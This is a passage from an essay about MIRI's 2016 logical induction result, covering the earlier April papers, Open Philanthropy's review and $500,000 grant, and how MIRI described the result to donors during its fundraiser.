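| Logical induction | 40% | 50% | 10% | 100% |

*Inductive Coherence* gets the total right. It sets three conditions, where "quickly" means in polynomial time:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
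- If a program can quickly list three sentences for each n, and the axioms prove that exactly one of the three is true, their probabilities on round n approach a total of 1.
- If a program can quickly list a sequence in which each sentence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on round n approaches a limit.

Other patterns follow by simple algebra. Suppose φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent. The probabilities of φₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction approach a total of 1, and so do those of ψₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the difference between the probabilities of φₙ and ψₙ approaches 0, even if the proofs of their equivalence are enormously long.

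The coin-tossing procedure with time limits meets these conditions. On round n it draws about 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions. If some program quickly lists only theorems, the procedure almost certainly draws it on a late enough round. Theorems can conflict only with claims that the axioms refute, and by then the procedure has very probably rejected those claims, so it accepts the list.

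This procedure doesn't count how often similar sentences have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted in the paper that they had no reason to expect it to assign a probability of 10% to "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7". For the same reason, the procedure might assign 60% to "it prints 2".

The other April paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), starts from frequencies and treats the problem as one of learning from experience when the answers arrive late. It assumes a pool of forecasters, each of which predicts some or all of the outcomes. Its algorithm, EvOp, copies the forecaster with the best record. The hard part is scoring the forecasters, because the delay between a prediction and its result can grow without limit.

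To see why, suppose that forecasters must predict one coin toss once, a second toss 10 times, a third 100 times and a fourth 1,000 times. They learn each result only after making all their predictions about that toss. The coins are fair, so the best prediction is always 50%. If the penalty is the squared error, this prediction adds 0.25 each time, or about 278 over all 1,111 predictions. A forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty gets a penalty of 0 when right and 1 when wrong. If the fourth coin lands heads, this forecaster's total is at most 111, even if the first three all landed tails. If it lands tails, the same limit applies to a forecaster who always predicts tails. After every toss, one of these two has a lower total than the forecaster who predicts 50%, so a method that ranks forecasters by total error never settles on the right one. Giving later predictions less weight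 doesn't solve the problem in general, because the number of predictions per toss might grow even faster.

EvOp compares two forecasters on only some of their predictions. After including one prediction, it skips the ones that follow until the result is known. Each coin now counts once, so the gamblers lose their advantage, and the sensible forecaster comes out ahead over many tosses.

The thinning makes learning extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their bounds on the learning time "weak" was an understatement. The guarantee also applies only where some forecaster in the pool already gives the best possible probabilities. For example, if one forecaster always gives 10% to "it prints 2", EvOp learns to copy it. If no forecaster does as well for 0 and 1, EvOp may give 80% to each. Garrabrant and colleagues conceded that there is no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities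 for a claim and its negation to add up to about 1.

The theorem about EvOp covers only outcomes produced at random, and mathematical facts are not random. To extend it, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor needed a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to a reasoner with limited computing time, but they knew of no satisfactory one.

Averaging the two methods' probabilities, as in the third row of the table, loses both advantages. A more basic obstacle is that the methods learn from different kinds of advice. The coin-tossing procedure learns from programs that assert particular sentences, so it can't use "one in ten of these is true", which doesn't identify a sentence to assert, while EvOp needs forecasters that give a probability for each outcome and so can't use "these three should add up to 1". MIRI reported that the two solutions appeared "quite difficult to reconcile"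 and ended its announcement by asking whether one algorithm could have both properties. Donors could therefore compare the September result with a problem that MIRI had stated publicly beforehand, although MIRI had chosen the problem itself.

### One market for both patterns

Traders can use both kinds of advice. Suppose a market prices the three outputs at the averages in the table, 50, 50 and 35 cents. One trader checks only whether the prices add up to a dollar. It sells one share of each for a total of $1.35 and owes exactly $1 when the result comes in, so it gains 35 cents whatever the program prints. Another trader uses only the fact that the program prints 2 a tenth of the time. It sells "prints 2" at 35 cents and pays out a dollar one time in ten, for an average gain of 25 cents. A market that neither trader can exploit must bring the price of "prints 2" towards 10 cents and the total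 towards a dollar. The other two prices must then add up to about 90 cents, which neither April method could guarantee.

Garrabrant and colleagues present the use of traders as a key difference from earlier ways of pooling experts. In the standard methods, each expert predicts what will happen. A trader instead sees the combined prices and only needs to find a mistake in them, so it can contribute a single piece of logic without any view about which sentences are true.

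The criterion also excludes the coin-toss gamblers, because it counts only traders whose possible losses are limited, and a gambler who bets on every prediction risks ten times as much on each toss as on the last. The trader in the proof about frequencies waits for old bets to settle before making new ones, and never has more than one share outstanding. EvOp's thinned-out series had included much the same precaution.

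The September paper also supplied the missing definition of randomness by defining pseudorandom sequences. A list of theorems meets that definition trivially, because any selection from it contains only true statements. The result about frequencies therefore implies, as a special case, that a logical inductor comes to assign high probability to theorems before it receives their proofs. In April, MIRI had needed two unrelated constructions for the two kinds of pattern.

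### What was borrowed and what was new

Garrabrant and colleagues credit earlier researchers with most of the parts of logical induction. The idea of assigning probabilities to every logical sentence came from Gaifman and Demski, and the weakened Dutch book from Hacking and Ellery Eells. Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that a theory of logical uncertainty must account for how much computation a problem needs. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used a prediction market to build a learning algorithm that bets on events.

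Logical induction draws most on the work of Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal way to predict a sequence of observations by considering every computable hypothesis and favouring the simple ones. No computer can run this method, but practical methods that combine the predictions of many experts work similarly. According to MIRI, logical induction filled a gap by providing a comparable theory for mathematical sentences.

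The use of continuity also had a precedent. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proved that a forecaster of yes-or-no events can always choose a probability at which a given betting strategy gains nothing, provided the strategy varies continuously with the forecast. MIRI's market maker chooses such probabilities for many sentences at once.

Other researchers had combined logic with probability for different purposes. Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, attach weights to logical rules within a limited subject. A network for reasoning about a computer program would need a separate item for every intermediate state of the program on every input, so using it would take nearly as much work as running the program.

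The main advance was a computable method that learned both logical relations and frequencies ahead of proof, for all the sentences of a language such as arithmetic. None of the earlier work had produced one. The same criterion also gave the results about self-knowledge and self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues found it "perhaps remarkable" that Solomonoff's framework and Gaifman's could be merged.

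"Logical Induction" makes the case for its algorithm with a list of seventeen requirements, twelve of which the algorithm meets. The demand for calibration, for example, goes back at least to Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century, and meeting other people's requirements is better evidence than meeting a list MIRI had invented. But MIRI still chose which requirements to include and how to make them precise, and there is, in the paper's words, "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm meets some of them.

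The five criteria that logical induction does not clearly meet include Gaifman's condition, efficiency and reasonable answers to "what if" questions. Another is an account of how explaining old facts should count as evidence for a new theory, as when general relativity explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but it does so by trying every efficient method, which does little to explain how a scientist thinks of a theory. Savage's request for a theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes also remained unmet.

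## How did Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's mathematics in 2016?

In 2016, before MIRI had published logical induction, Open Philanthropy extensively reviewed MIRI's mathematics. The foundation was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" and doubted that the work would do much to reduce risks from AI. It gave MIRI $500,000. Logical induction was one of the five results it reviewed, but no outside expert assessed that result.

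### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy: logical induction, the two April papers, Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* (an unfinished draft on logical uncertainty), and Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (a 2015 paper about software that reasons about its own proofs). Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid MIRI's work with Paul Christiano, who was one of the reviewers.

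Christiano was one of the foundation's four technical advisers, with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of the four reviewed each paper except logical induction. The foundation also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Each paper had two outside reviews, apart from the one on theorem proving, which had one because so few people knew the subject. (That makes seven reviews from eight people, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference.)

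Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of the mathematics largely separately from its value for safety. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the outside reviewers to judge whether the results were new, hard to get and significant for their subject. The advisers had to say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would help with AI risk. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Dewey, Beckstead, the foundation's director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

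Open Philanthropy reviewed logical induction much less thoroughly. MIRI had not yet written up the result, so Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews. MIRI had also asked for confidentiality, so Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviews. MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about this until it could study a finished paper.

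Some of the advisers had disagreed with MIRI for years. Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei met MIRI's leaders in October 2013 to discuss its strategy, and Karnofsky opens the transcript (MIRI 2014) by saying that the three of them often complained to each other about it. MIRI (2014) also summarized Steinhardt's view that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. By 2016 all four advisers had co-written a research agenda of their own, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI. Earlier disagreements may have influenced the advisers' views on relevance, but they don't explain why the outside reviewers of the April papers were also unimpressed.

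### The verdict on the mathematics

The paper on theorem proving did best. An operating system that must never overwrite a certain file might still be allowed to rewrite its own code. Before it installs a new version, it should check a proof that the new version is safe, and that version must be able to check its own successor. Gödel's theorems prevent a system from simply trusting all proofs in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that supports a chain of such checks of any length the user chooses, provided the user assumes that larger and larger infinite sets exist.

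The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried the tool on an actual self-updating program.

The outside reviewers were much less impressed by *Inductive Coherence*, the April paper about respecting logical relations. One found it clearly written and its theorems apparently correct, but saw no reason to think its conditions were the right ones. The reviewer also complained that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and suspected that no program could tell how close an early estimate was to its final value. Logical inductors have a closely related defect. The same reviewer was enthusiastic about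 the general area but thought that MIRI's researchers, though smart, had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that the lack of natural examples was a weakness. He was less worried about the doubly exponential running time. To him it mainly meant that the method was computable, which was progress because existing ideal methods of prediction, such as Solomonoff's, cannot run on any computer. On sensibilities, he said MIRI deliberately looked for questions that fitted badly into established fields, hoping that some deep problems were merely ill-suited to the usual methods rather than especially hard.

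*Asymptotic Convergence*, the April paper about learning from late answers, received the harshest reviews. One outside reviewer found several problems in the main proof. For example, it applied an inequality that holds only for fixed quantities to a random one. The reviewer said these problems left the result unestablished, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer thought a postdoc or junior professor who knew the field could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The second reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive them "in a day or two".

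Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. He also agreed with nearly everything in the second review, including that the algorithm was easy to come up with. He later said that MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week. The first reviewer had asked why MIRI did not use the standard method, which gives each forecaster a weight that shrinks as its errors accumulate. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's coin-toss example, where it ends up giving nearly all the weight to whichever gambler guessed the latest coin correctly.

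The reviews of *Optimal Predictors* were very mixed, and Open Philanthropy did not publish them. In its summary of the advisers' discussion, it compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. The comparison covered only the selected results, and three of the four advisers had not reviewed logical induction.

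### The verdict on relevance

Most of the advisers did not think solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some thought a version of MIRI's approach could be valuable if somebody pursued it well. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of relevance "particularly tentative".

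One adviser called the theorem-proving paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so the problem in the paper would probably never arise. Another adviser was also sceptical, but thought the paper about as promising as other proposals for safety research. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work.

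The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* gave the most detailed criticism. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now. A system that fails to notice a pattern can be perfectly safe if it knows how unsure it is, and a system that satisfies the paper's conditions can still be certain today of something false, as long as it would correct the mistake after more computation. The objection also applies to logical induction, because its criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day.

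The same adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Q-learning, a common way of training a program by trial and error, tends to overestimate how good the program's situation is. Double Q-learning, then a recent variant, corrects this bias and had improved the performance of real systems. Soares had nothing against such work, but he expected the machine learning community to do it anyway, so MIRI would add less by working on it.

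Soares thought two other disagreements mattered more. He was much more pessimistic than the advisers about making a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. In an online question session that MIRI (2016) held in October during its fundraiser, he said that he and Christiano both saw the first disagreement as a central reason they worked on different projects, although other advisers might not. Better proofs in the April papers would not have settled either disagreement.

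The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* took a position closer to MIRI's. This adviser found logical uncertainty very interesting and thought that systems we understand better in theory are probably safer, which was "already a relatively good reason" to study it. But the adviser thought the paper barely touched the problem. The paper assumed that a forecaster who does well on short computations also does well on long ones, and the hard question is when that is true.

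### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought that it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount similar to what it expected to offer its stronger academic grantees, but said that MIRI's research alone did not merit this comparison. The grant also reflected several other considerations:

- **Doubt about the review.** Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics for the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it.
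- **Past influence.** MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values since at least 2001, when very few others paid attention to the problem. The advisers and the foundation's staff generally agreed that this deserved some support.
- **More researchers and more approaches.** The foundation expected MIRI to draw new people into the field, mostly without taking them away from leading AI laboratories. It also valued having some researchers who looked for ways that standard approaches might fail.
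- **Room for improvement.** MIRI had only recently turned to full-time research, and its new machine learning programme might produce work that the foundation liked better.
- **Time spent on the review.** MIRI's senior staff had put a great deal of work into it, and the foundation thought that this justified part of the money.

The foundation also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and that MIRI's staff had too little practical experience of machine learning. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but after two years it would probably want a stronger case for the relevance of the research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

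This was the largest grant MIRI had ever received. The foundation made it despite its opinion of MIRI's mathematics, though a donor who knew only the amount might have taken it as praise for that work. When MIRI announced the grant on 6 September, it told supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and linked to them (MIRI, 2016).

### A verdict that MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave the following probabilities for the outside reviews and warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

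| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favourable review |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews |

Soares also predicted many of the reviewers' reasons. He expected outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find its mathematics correct but not clearly hard, and to be unsure what problem the paper was meant to solve. He expected reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from its field. Two of his other predictions were less accurate. He gave only a 10% chance of a good review to the paper that got the best one, and he said he would be quite surprised if anyone found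 serious technical flaws.

Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had explained in an email why good work might not impress experts. He thought progress in AI safety then mostly meant clarifying concepts, and he gave the example of an AI's off switch. People first joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Then someone realises that making the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses it is an open problem. Later someone solves the problem by assuming unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a version that works in practice. The first proposal for such an AI, by Stuart Armstrong, failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress because people who knew about it would not face the same danger unprepared.

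Yudkowsky expected that the techniques people eventually use would have simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Yudkowsky regarded a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". If he was right, it hardly matters whether a graduate student could have derived a result in two days. But plenty of unimportant results are simple too, and Yudkowsky's email gives an outsider no way to tell which simple results are important. His view also weakens the case for treating a difficult theorem as evidence of progress, and donors without technical training would have to treat logical induction that way.

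Bad reviews are weaker evidence against MIRI's research if they were likely even with the research going well. Soares believed that it was going well and still gave a 92% chance that the outside reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* would fall short of "good". Suppose a donor accepts this figure, initially thinks the research is equally likely to be going well or badly, and thinks such reviews would be 99% likely if it were going badly. The reviews should then lower the donor's confidence that the research is going well only from 50% to about 48%.

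However, the donor needs some independent reason to accept the 92%, because an applicant doing poor work could make the same prediction. Soares had also seen reviews of *Inductive Coherence* from an AI conference, and he expected the new ones to be similar. Predicting them showed that he knew how MIRI's work looked to outsiders, but not that the outsiders were wrong. The reasons in the reviews, such as a gap in a proof, carry weight whether or not anyone predicted them, and Soares conceded that the results were easy.

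Dewey's doubts are harder to discount. He had far more time than the outside reviewers and knew MIRI well, yet the foundation said it was still unconvinced after much effort to understand the case for the research. Dewey published his own reasons in 2017. Soares blamed much of this on his own explanations. He had overestimated how many concepts he and the foundation's staff shared, and a summary Dewey wrote midway through the review revealed many misunderstandings. This is plausible, but it would not have reassured a donor, who had much less chance than Dewey of hearing the argument properly explained.

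Soares also thought Open Philanthropy had reviewed the wrong things. He considered the two April papers a single result, interesting because the two methods were hard to combine, but Open Philanthropy sent them out for review separately. MIRI had also submitted a paper, later presented at a leading AI conference, about agents that must predict one another. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

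He later called this an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Beckstead that the April papers were weak evidence about MIRI's technical work, whoever reviewed them, but he believed the staff had thought he was objecting only to the outside reviews. He was therefore surprised when the decision relied heavily on the advisers' opinions of the same papers, and the staff did not expect this reaction.

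At least one adviser noticed what Soares considered important. The reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper, and could imagine that difficulty leading to something more exciting. When MIRI announced the grant, it told supporters that the two papers had led directly to a more significant result, logical induction, and that it was therefore more confident than the reviewers that the papers were important steps. MIRI published the logical induction result six days later.

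## How was the result presented to donors?

MIRI made strong claims to donors about the mathematics of logical induction and much more cautious ones about its value for safety. MIRI's shortest descriptions of the result, including the one on its fundraising page, left out the algorithm's limitations. Its staff discussed those limitations most openly when answering donors' questions.

### The announcement and the talks

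Soares wrote MIRI's announcement of 12 September 2016. Most of it explains the criterion and lists nine things that every logical inductor does. He called the algorithm computable but inefficient, and warned that a work this large undoubtedly still contained bugs. He also suggested that the criterion might capture some of what people mean by good reasoning when time is limited, as the ban on Dutch books does in ordinary probability theory. These points all concern mathematics and the theory of reasoning.

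Soares saw "a good chance" that the result would open new lines of study in metamathematics, decision theory, game theory and the theory of systems that reason about themselves. He was only "cautiously optimistic" about problems related to alignment.

Soares described one possible safety application in a footnote. Suppose an AI system learns what people want by watching what they do, and it sees someone make an unforced losing move in chess. If the system assumes that people reason perfectly, it must conclude that the player wanted to lose. A better system would allow for players who cannot work out all the consequences of their moves, and Soares thought logical induction might supply an idealised model of such players. He offered this as an idea for later research. In another footnote, he suggested that logical induction might, like Solomonoff's method, lead to new practical ways of combining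 many predictors.

Supporters had heard about the result five weeks earlier, in August, when Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, spoke about it at a San Francisco conference for effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. EA Global (2016) listed his talk as "Logical induction — progress in AI alignment". The abstract began with MIRI's interest in the safety and control of highly advanced AI, and the talk was to cover some implications for what a very powerful system could learn.

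Critch introduced the result differently to logicians at the University of Pennsylvania that November. In his abstract for their Logic and Computation Seminar, Critch (2016) first asked whether there is a principled way to assign probabilities to conjectures before anyone proves or disproves them. The logicians could assess his answer without having an opinion about AI. The title of the August talk made a stronger claim, because solving this problem is progress in alignment only if the problem matters for alignment. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that it did.

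In his 2016 slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch gave a reason to think logical uncertainty does matter to alignment. He expected people who took other approaches to have to deal with it eventually, "implicitly or explicitly", and the approaches to converge to some extent as a result. But if dealing with it implicitly is enough, engineers might manage without MIRI's theory. The slides also compared logical uncertainty with probability theory and the theory of rational choice, each of which has a short list of axioms that defines its ideal reasoner. Critch put three question marks where the axioms for logical uncertainty would go.

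### The autumn fundraiser

MIRI opened its fundraiser on 16 September, four days after the announcement. On the fundraising page, MIRI (2016) listed the paper first among three major developments of the previous three weeks. The other two were Open Philanthropy's grant and a new centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI described logical induction in one sentence, as a way to learn sensible probabilities for claims about mathematics and computation before anyone has proved them. It did not mention that the method was impractical or explain how it would help make AI safe.

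MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016) called the paper "our big announcement this month" and described an algorithm that learns to assign reasonable probabilities to "mathematical, empirical, and self-referential claims". This summarized the theorems accurately, but a reader who had not opened the paper or the September announcement could easily have mistaken the algorithm for a program that somebody might run.

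MIRI was raising money for its research in general. Its basic target of $750,000 would let it carry out its growth plans. It also set targets of $1 million and $1.25 million, and said that reaching them would let it more confidently pay a larger pool of outside researchers to do early work on logical induction and on its machine learning programme. It expected to spend $2–2.2 million in 2017 and had enough money for about 14 months.

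MIRI counted that December that 251 donors had given $589,248, about $160,000 less than the basic target, though its other counts differ slightly. According to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), the total nearly doubled in the final week. MIRI's best guess was that it fell short because more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. In November, MIRI (2016) told its supporters that it needed the missing $160,000 to go ahead with its plans for 2017, and they had given it by 22 December.

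The fundraiser was MIRI's second largest, and its income for the whole year rose by 44% to $2,285,200, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). The increase was about $700,000, less than the combined $800,000 from Open Philanthropy ($500,000) and a donor named Blake Borgeson ($300,000). MIRI had secured both contributions before it published the paper, so its income is little evidence that publication brought in extra money.

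### The 2020 benchmark

In October, Soares used the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to make a fuller case for donating (MIRI 2016). He explained how the research related to safety, which the fundraising page had not done. He thought people could align only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human systems, and he expected developers to miss those designs unless they had a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reason. MIRI therefore tried to supply ideas that might lead to more understandable designs. Soares added that he and his colleagues had not yet written up most of the thinking behind this, and that Open Philanthropy's grant was "not a full endorsement".

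A year earlier, he had set MIRI the "very ambitious" benchmark of developing "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". He now told donors that logical induction was "a promising step in that direction".

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect its observations and rewards, gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. The agent is also separate from the world it predicts and has more computing power than everything in that world. Because its hypotheses don't include the machine it runs on, it cannot properly consider a plan that would damage that machine.

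A naturalized version of AIXI would be part of its world and smaller than it, as any real system must be. Soares first described this goal in June 2015, when someone asked in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* what MIRI hoped to achieve in five years (Soares, 2015). He meant a solid theoretical understanding of how to build a safe general AI by brute force, given unlimited computing power. AIXI doesn't provide this. His example, also used in *MIRI's Approach*, was a program for making as much diamond as possible, which no one has written.

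He named two of the missing pieces: a theory of how a system should evaluate the consequences of actions it might not take, and an account of good reasoning by something smaller than what it reasons about. Logical induction contributes to the second, because a logical inductor can make sensible predictions about computations that are too long for it to run. It leaves the first largely open, and it includes no method for giving a system a goal such as making diamond.

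MIRI did not meet the benchmark. In November 2018 Soares still described MIRI's understanding of alignment as "far from complete", and by the end of 2020 MIRI had not announced a theory that met the benchmark. It kept most of its new results private from 2018, so its publications are incomplete, but it would have had a strong reason to announce such a theory. Related work was also unfinished years later. An update to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), another mathematical programme for alignment, reports more open problems ready to work on than researchers to do the work.

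The missed date is weak evidence against MIRI's research, because Soares had called five years "a pretty wildly optimistic timeline" when he first proposed it. He left that phrase out of the October appeal. "Very ambitious" conveys some of the same doubt, but a donor could reasonably have taken "benchmark" to mean something MIRI had a fair chance of achieving.

### What donors asked

Gregory Lewis, commenting on the October appeal, distinguished two criticisms of MIRI: its research probably wouldn't do much to reduce the risk from AI, and its results were unimpressive in any case. He had some sympathy with both but worried more about the second, because the problem was so obscure that a variety of approaches seemed desirable. A strong theorem could therefore matter a great deal to a donor like Lewis, even if it did nothing to show that the research was relevant.

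He found the "buzz around logical induction" promising. But he thought that the people blogging about it were already close to MIRI, and that an earlier decision theory result, which MIRI had also regarded as a major success, had so far been underwhelming. He did not think that the hope of better future evidence easily justified an organisation that spent $2 million a year.

Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, told another reader that MIRI was submitting the logical induction paper to journals. He called it a good example of work that was both useful as research and likely to attract academic collaborators. He thought *Optimal Predictors*, the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers, was also useful but not very suitable for academic outreach.

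On 12 October MIRI answered questions on the same forum. Soares recalled that in June 2015 he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years:

- reasoning well, in the long run, about unproved logical claims;
- identifying the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal;
- learning about a world from inside it;
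- making a system's goals refer to the right things in a realistic model of the world;
- reasoning about the behaviour of smarter reasoners.

He said logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of them, but didn't say which. The first and last are most likely, since the paper is about logical uncertainty and includes the theorem about trusting one's future self.

By this measure MIRI had succeeded in 15 months. Soares had also said in February 2016 that he would lose confidence in the approach if five years passed without results of this calibre, and he told donors that that outcome had seemed a real possibility. Passing a test stated in advance is better evidence than praise afterwards. But "serious progress" is vague, and Soares was judging his own organisation. The test also measured whether MIRI could make progress on problems it had chosen, not whether solving them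 would make AI safer.

Someone else asked how the unexpected result had changed MIRI's strategy. Soares replied that the strategy hadn't changed much, partly because "it isn't that big a result". He found the result "definitely mathematically exciting" and thought it answered several longstanding philosophical problems. But he said "it's not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level" and was not very useful on its own. The result had mainly increased his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its way of tackling big, vague problems.

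Soares's account was the most candid one donors received. The fundraising page had presented the paper as an achievement, but Soares now asked donors to see it chiefly as a sign that the group could produce more such achievements, which together might help with alignment.

His colleague and co-author Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was more enthusiastic. He called the framework "a large step forward" and said it was already giving preliminary insights into decision theory. He said researchers could now write down models of agents that use logical inductors to understand the world, and that in some cases these agents learned sensible beliefs about their own actions. But he was answering a question about gaps in the theory of good reasoning, while Soares was discussing how much work remained to get from that theory to a safe system.

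One of MIRI's researchers also predicted how specialists would receive the paper. The researcher considered machine learning researchers who think AIXI is a useful theory and who spend a couple of hours on logical induction, and gave a 70% chance that at least 40% of them would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The researcher also thought that about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesian probability and Gödel's incompleteness theorem might find the result quite interesting. These predictions covered only people already inclined to like such work. The questioner had also invited predictions about the paper's impact, but the researcher made none about AI safety.

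Bensinger drew the distinction most clearly when someone asked how a person with only college mathematics should evaluate MIRI. He told them to ask first whether MIRI was working on the right problems and then, if so, whether it was making reasonable progress. On the first question, he mentioned both a grant for the agenda from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers. He cited logical induction only on the second question, contrasting the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's favourable opinion of it with the reviewers' low opinion of the April papers.

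Soares was also asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of the year. He said the staff had probably spent too much time writing up results and proposals, such as "Logical Induction". It was important to get that paper right, he said, but they could have written less and done it faster. Donors had reason to see this differently, since a carefully written proof was one of the few things they could have checked independently.

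### MIRI grades its own year

In its review of 2016, published in March 2017, MIRI called logical induction "possibly our most significant technical result to date". It also graded its progress in each research area and compared the grades with its earlier predictions.

| Research area | Predicted progress | MIRI's own grade |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world from inside it | Sizable | Sizable |
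| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Trusting a smarter successor | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Systems that tolerate and accept correction of errors | Modest | Limited |
| Systems that learn human values | Modest | Weak to modest |

The third row is the most favorable to logical induction. MIRI had seen no major advance on trust between a system and its successors since about 2012, and had planned to give the problem less attention until other tools were available. Logical induction then proved "surprisingly useful" for several unsolved versions of the problem. A result that helps with problems it was not designed for is more likely to reflect something basic, and MIRI took this as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to the theory of intelligence.

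The last two rows are the areas most directly about making a system do what people want, and MIRI had intended to put more effort into them that year. MIRI attributed the disappointing grades partly to the work being at an early stage and partly to the time its staff had spent writing. A supporter who read the whole review would have learned that these two areas had gone poorly in MIRI's best year for theory. MIRI stated this openly, but it had assigned the grades itself and no outsider had checked them.

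### The 2018 strategy post

In a November 2018 strategy post for supporters and for engineers it hoped to hire, MIRI argued that it was well placed to carry out deconfusion, its name for making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. Soares wrote that MIRI had some history of success at this, "according to me, at least". He listed the modern understanding that accidents with AI are an important risk, early statements of several alignment problems, new theories of decision-making, and logical induction.

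He chose logical induction as the example to explain, and said it gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they talk about mathematics. He called it "an interesting hint" and "not a full answer", and considered it relevant to AI because AI systems might also use probabilities when they reason about mathematics. His wording was more cautious, even about the theory, than in 2016, when he told donors that the result answered a number of longstanding philosophical problems.

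Anna Salamon, the MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the post, said more bluntly that the result had "no practical engineering at all", and that MIRI had nevertheless "tried paranoidly" to make sure it wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She meant this as a defence of MIRI, but it would have done little to persuade a reader who did not already value deconfusion.

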